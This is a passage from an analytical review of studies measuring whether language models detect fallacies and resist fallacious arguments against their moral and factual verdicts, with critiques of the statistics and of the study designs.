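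Henselmans and colleagues tested how well nine models could defend their verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the pattern of reasoning in each answer and adapted Walton's critical questions for that pattern to the case. The tested model replied to these questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. People settled disagreements about whether a defence had failed.

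A defence counted as a failure if it completely missed any criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% of scored cases, Llama 3.3 in 50.6% and GPT-5.4 in 1.0%. Models contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of all cases. In weak defences, they more often qualified a claim with words such as "might" and "could" after a question challenging it.

The scoring doesn't separate justified qualifications from unjustified ones. If a question exposes a real gap, the model should narrow its claim, and Claude's high failure rate could partly come from doing so. A matched version would ask two questions about the same argument, one that exposes a gap and one that only sounds damaging, and compare how much the model narrows its claim after each. The published protocol uses only questions that fit the argument, so it tests whether models can support their own reasoning but not whether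 someone else's bad reasoning would change their verdict.

### Fallacies aimed at moral verdicts

The closest test so far is a small part of *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026). The researchers had models reason about moral cases in four steps, and another model identified which ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics of duty, dominated each step. They then took 40 of these chains of reasoning from two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Half of the chains kept largely to one theory, and the rest switched between theories. The researchers challenged each verdict in three ways and counted a change whenever the model reported that it had modified or reversed its judgement.

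| Challenge | Reasoning that kept to one theory | Reasoning that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | 95% | 100% |
| Emotional manipulation | 70% | 85% |
| Reframing in terms of consequences | 40% | 80% |

Huang, Kwak and An conclude that models are more resistant when their reasoning is consistent. Overall, the models changed 68.3% of verdicts that rested on one theory and 88.3% of the others. The reported p-value of 0.015 overstates the evidence for this difference because it was calculated as if the 120 challenges were independent, but each chain of reasoning received three. Each percentage in the table also rests on only 20 cases.

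The very high figures for appeals to authority could come from a model like C, which gives way to everyone. There was no bare assertion or sound argument for comparison, and a "modified" judgement may only state the same verdict more carefully. Reframing a case in terms of consequences also isn't necessarily a fallacy. If someone points out that keeping a promise would lead to someone's death, a model that had overlooked this should probably change its verdict. The low figure of 40% might therefore partly reflect refusals to accept good arguments.

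Emotional wording can also affect how models judge both good and bad moral claims. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that expressions of compassion raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings of unreasonable claims by 1.47 points on average but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 1.48. Negative emotions lowered the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones. The experiment compares reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, but it doesn't compare good arguments with fallacious ones, and a fallacious argument may support a true claim.

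A limited search of the literature in October 2026 found no study that tests how labelled fallacies and their sound counterparts affect models' moral verdicts. Until someone runs such a test, a model that often changes its verdicts could be like A or C, and one that rarely does could be like B or D.

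## Does detection predict resistance?

A detection test needs only one question per argument. A resistance test needs several conversations per argument and sound counterparts for comparison. It would save a lot of work if detection scores told us how well models resist bad arguments. There is a simple argument that they do:

1. A model that can detect a fallacy when asked will notice it unasked.
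2. A model that has noticed a fallacy will discount the argument.
3. So a model that detects more fallacies when asked will resist more of them.

### From detecting to noticing

When asked about the fallacious scenes in ISFallacy, the Chinese dialogue dataset, GPT-4-Turbo called 94.3% of them fallacious, but it noticed the fallacy unprompted in only 27.1%. If both tests used the same scenes, GPT-4-Turbo noticed at most 29% of the fallacies it could detect, and DeepSeek-R1 at most 57%. The true shares could be higher than these limits if some of the "yes" answers came from habit, because the models would then have detected fewer fallacies than their scores suggest.

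A defender of the argument could reply that the models noticed more fallacies than they mentioned, and this is probably true of GPT-4-Turbo, which noticed more than twice as many when it played a critical character. Niu and colleagues also report that it noticed 22.4% of fallacies when the characters were family and 30.0% when its own character had the higher rank. These roles don't change what the model knows about fallacies. Asking a model to detect fallacies measures what it can do, but how often it detects them in conversation depends heavily on the role it is playing.

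### From noticing to discounting

In the LoFa exchange about the World Cup, Llama-3.1-70B pointed out that the persuader was redefining "host" and then accepted the new definition. One exchange doesn't show how often this happens. The models reply to each argument before they answer the question again, so Shen and colleagues could count how often models objected to the reasoning before giving in.

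Shen and colleagues also examined a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, by translating its internal state at each layer into the word it was closest to producing. In two cases where a fallacy changed the model's answer, "None" or "neither" appeared in the middle layers before the wrong answer appeared in the later ones. In a case where the model kept its answer, "none" also appeared, but with lower probability. They interpret these words as a sign of conflict between the model's knowledge and the persuader's claims. If they are right, internal doubt doesn't always stop a model from changing its answer. But three cases are very few, and "none" may not express doubt about the argument.

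### Resisting without detecting

A model can also resist a fallacy it hasn't noticed. If it is sure that oxygen is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, it can ignore an argument for silicon without finding the flaw. LoFa makes this kind of resistance more likely, because it tests a model only on questions that the model has answered correctly and defended against a bare claim. A settled opinion on a moral question can have the same effect, even if the model is poor at detecting fallacies.

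GPT-3.5-Turbo noticed 21.4% of the fallacies in ISFallacy and resisted 65.7% of those in LoFa. It may have noticed a larger share in LoFa, where the fallacies are easier to spot, but the figures are consistent with GPT-3.5-Turbo often resisting for reasons other than noticing the fallacy.

These exceptions show that detection is neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance. It could still be a useful predictor, even if it doesn't cause resistance.

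### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that detection predicts resistance could mean any of the following:

- Models that detect more fallacies also resist more of them.
- A model is best at resisting the types of fallacy that it is best at detecting.
- A model is more likely to resist a particular argument if it can detect the flaw in that argument.

Someone choosing between two models needs to know whether models that detect fallacies better also resist them better, while someone looking for a model's weak points needs to know whether the types of fallacy it detects poorly are also the ones it resists poorly. The reasoning that a model will discount an argument if it notices the flaw is about particular arguments. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, newer models might do better on tests of both detection and resistance even if detecting a flaw never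 helps any model resist it.

### Comparing models

ISFallacy provides scores for five models. The table ranks them from best (1) to worst (5).

| Model | Detection | Classification | Unprompted recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

A rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For five models, it equals 1 − 6S/120, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The correlation with unprompted recognition is 0.2 for detection (S = 16) and 0.7 for classification (S = 6).

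With only five models, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. If the models were ordered at random, 47 of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation of at least 0.2, and 14 would give at least 0.7. Removing just one model, GPT-4-Turbo, raises the correlation for detection from 0.2 to 0.8. Leaving out the follow-up interview and counting only the models' direct replies gives correlations across all five models of 0.6 for detection and 0.9 for classification. The four correlations that include all five models are positive, which is mildly encouraging, but they are also consistent with a weak relationship or none.

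These correlations are about noticing, and ISFallacy doesn't report a resistance rate. LoFa does, but only GPT-3.5-Turbo has both a detection score in ISFallacy and a resistance score in LoFa. DeepSeek-V3 also appears in both studies, but Niu and colleagues report only its unprompted recognition. If we also match GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B with Llama-3.1-70B, the models rank in the same order for detection and resistance, with the GPT-4 models first and GPT-3.5-Turbo last. With three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

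Shen and colleagues report a "clear positive correlation" between writing sound arguments and resisting fallacious ones, based on two models. DeepSeek-V3 wrote sound arguments more often than GPT-4 and was more resistant overall. But any two models that differ on both measures will correlate perfectly, either positively or negatively, so this is hardly evidence. The resistance ranking also reverses on LoFa's yes-or-no questions, where GPT-4 resisted 91.1% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 79.2%.

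### Comparing types of fallacy

Neither study reports detection scores by fallacy type. The nearest comparison uses unprompted recognition. The datasets share five types, and both studies tested GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Fallacy | Noticed in ISFallacy | Resisted in LoFa |
|---|---|---|
| False dilemma | 38.6% | 67.5% |
| Hasty generalisation | 21.9% | 75.7% |
| Straw man | 21.9% | 58.5% |
| Ad hominem | 20.5% | 73.6% |
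| Red herring | 13.3% | 75.1% |

Across the five fallacy types, the rank correlation between detection and resistance is about −0.4. It is −0.5 when matching the GPT-4 models and −0.7 when matching the two 70B Llama models. The models therefore tended to be more resistant to the fallacies they detected less often. The three results aren't independent, because they use the same two sets of arguments, and five types is as small a sample as five models.

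Differences between the datasets could explain the negative relationship between detection and resistance. In ISFallacy, a husband can expose a false dilemma by suggesting a third plan for the weekend. In LoFa, a red herring about asteroids is irrelevant to a model's answer about the Earth's crust, so the model can keep that answer without pointing out the change of subject.

Classification scores on textbook examples, by contrast, do match how well the Llama models in LoFa resisted circular reasoning and equivocation. Models named circular reasoning in LOGIC more accurately than any other type and did badly on equivocation, and the Llama models resisted circular reasoning far more often than equivocation. But nearly every system missed circular reasoning in the Italian social media posts, so someone using the Italian scores would have predicted low resistance to it. DeepSeek-V3 also resisted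 equivocation almost as often as circular reasoning, so a single ranking of fallacies by ease of detection can't predict the weak points of both DeepSeek-V3 and the Llama models.

The best evidence for a link between detection and resistance comes from equivocation. On the joke questions that Xu and colleagues collected, Llama 3.1 recognised equivocation in 51% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 89%. In LoFa, the Llama 3.1 models resisted it 20–29% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 87%. This compares only two model families and uses two different DeepSeek models, but the gaps are large and in the expected direction.

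### Comparing single arguments

To find out whether detecting a flaw helps a model resist an argument, a tester has to use the same arguments twice. In one conversation, she asks the model whether an argument is fallacious. In another, she uses the same argument to challenge the model's answer, without warning. The counts below are invented.

| | Resisted | Gave way | Total | Share resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
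| Detected | 112 | 48 | 160 | 70% |
| Not detected | 24 | 16 | 40 | 60% |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 | 68% |

This model resists 10 percentage points more often when it can detect the flaw. Even if detection caused the whole difference, teaching the model to detect the 40 fallacies it misses would make it resist only four more arguments, raising its resistance rate from 68% to 70%. The gap is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 27 points. The tester would need about 1,150 arguments to have an 80% chance of finding a true gap of this size.

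Separate detection and resistance scores can't replace the table. A model that detects 80% of 200 fallacies and resists 68% might resist none of the 40 it fails to detect and 85% of those it detects, a gap of 85 points. It might instead resist all 40 and only 60% of the detected ones, a gap of −40 points.

Neither Niu et al. nor Shen et al. reports such a table. A search in October 2026 found no other study that does, but it was too limited to rule one out.

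The tester should also repeat each conversation, since a model may detect a flaw once and miss it the next time. Niu and colleagues generated five replies to each of 100 scenes with a small DeepSeek model and found that its recognition was stable in 89% of cases. They regard this as robust recognition, but a model that missed the same fallacies every time would also be stable, and they don't report in how many of the 100 scenes it detected a fallacy.

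### Other explanations for a link

Even a large and certain gap might have nothing to do with detection. Suppose the tester divides the 200 arguments according to whether the model is familiar with the subject:

| | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 96 of 120 resisted (80%) | 16 of 40 resisted (40%) |
| Not detected | 16 of 20 resisted (80%) | 8 of 20 resisted (40%) |

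The totals are the same as before, but the gap has disappeared. Familiarity with a topic makes the model better at detecting flaws and, separately, more confident in its answer. A model with information about how prisons work can identify the option missing from "execute murderers or leave them free", and it may also be confident in its answer about executions. On moral questions, the tester should therefore record the model's confidence in its verdict beforehand and use fallacious arguments for both sides of each dispute.

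A model's general tendency to agree or to find fault could distort the results. A model that tends to say "yes" will agree that an argument is fallacious when asked, and will also agree with the argument when someone uses it to persuade, which would make detection seem linked to weak resistance. A model that tends to find fault will call every argument fallacious and reject every argument, which would make detection seem protective even though the model can't tell good arguments from bad. Including sound versions of the arguments in both tests would expose both tendencies.

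General capability is the likeliest explanation for a correlation across models, since stronger models do better on many unrelated tests. It doesn't follow that they are free of fallacies in their own reasoning. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, studied errors that a psychological theory predicts people will make. According to the theory, people treat premises as raising a question with several possible answers and discard some of the answers too early. A moral example would be:

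> Either he broke his promise and wronged her, or he was ill and had an excuse. He broke his promise. So he wronged her.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because he may have broken his promise while he was ill. In a similar problem about playing cards, 60% of people accepted the fallacious conclusion.

Richardson and colleagues generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy, and asked 38 models, the newest from early 2025, what followed, if anything. On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were logically correct. This share was unrelated to the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Among the wrong answers, however, the share that matched the predicted human fallacy rose with the rating (rank correlation 0.36, p = 0.03). Earlier, in *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus (2023) found that human-like fallacious judgements increased from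 18% in GPT-3 to 34% in GPT-4.

The 2025 result is about the kind of mistakes models make, not how many. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's rating and the number of fallacies it committed. The study also didn't measure resistance, since nobody tried to persuade the models, but it is a reason not to assume that a capable model is protected. A model might accept a user's fallacy because it tends to reason the same way, though the study didn't test this.

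### Changing the prompt or the training

Comparing the same model before and after a change to its prompt or training removes some of these problems. If the change improves detection or noticing, a tester can check whether resistance improves too.

Playing a critical character helped GPT-4-Turbo most with faulty generalisations, where its unprompted recognition rose from 27% to 82%. The paper's example of that fallacy, about the manager and his experienced staff, is a fairly good argument, so some of the gain may come from the model criticising reasonable arguments. Niu and colleagues didn't measure whether playing the character also made the model harder to persuade.

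A more direct method would be to have the model check each argument for fallacies before it answers. Neither ISFallacy nor LoFa tests this. The closest is LoFa's step-by-step prompt, which made GPT-4 more resistant to most fallacies but not to appeals to authority. That prompt doesn't mention fallacies, so the improvement could come from the model recalling relevant facts.

Earlier detection results suggest that such a check might also make models reject sound arguments. With Singh's simple question, Llama-3.3-70B flagged every fallacious argument but also about three-quarters of the sound ones. If it ignored every argument it flagged, it would resist all the fallacies but also dismiss most of the sound arguments. Kim and Flanigan saw a similar problem when they told models to ignore unsupported outside opinion, which reduced helpful changes almost as much as harmful ones. A fallacy check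 therefore needs a low false alarm rate to be worth using, even if the model always acts on the results.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, researchers trained a small Gemma-4 model to argue well, hoping that this would also improve its moral judgement. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that no action could fulfil both of the conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and the training rewarded those it judged better.

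They then tested the model on other material:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive but also more likely to accept the user's framing. The tested model scored its own replies for framing, but a larger model rescored them and also found an increase, of 4.3 points. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that a model rewarded for giving verdicts uses the easiest premise available, the one in the prompt.

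By one measure, the model's ability to judge arguments hardly changed. On pairs of human-written arguments where it gave a clear preference both before and after training, it agreed with human ratings 82.4% of the time before and 82.2% after. But it became a less reliable judge overall, failing to reach a consistent preference on 47.3% of all pairs, up from 33.5%. This makes the study weaker evidence that judging arguments and resisting a user are separate abilities. The study also used only one small model, with a single training run for each version, and tested no fallacious arguments. Accepting a user's framing is related to accepting a false dilemma, but a framing can also be reasonable.

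In another experiment, the researchers put four chosen examples in the prompt instead of training the model. The model then sided with the storyteller in 26.8% of cases, down from 45.3%, but by its own scoring it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%. A model can thus become harder to influence in one way and easier in another, and a single detection score could not have predicted both changes.
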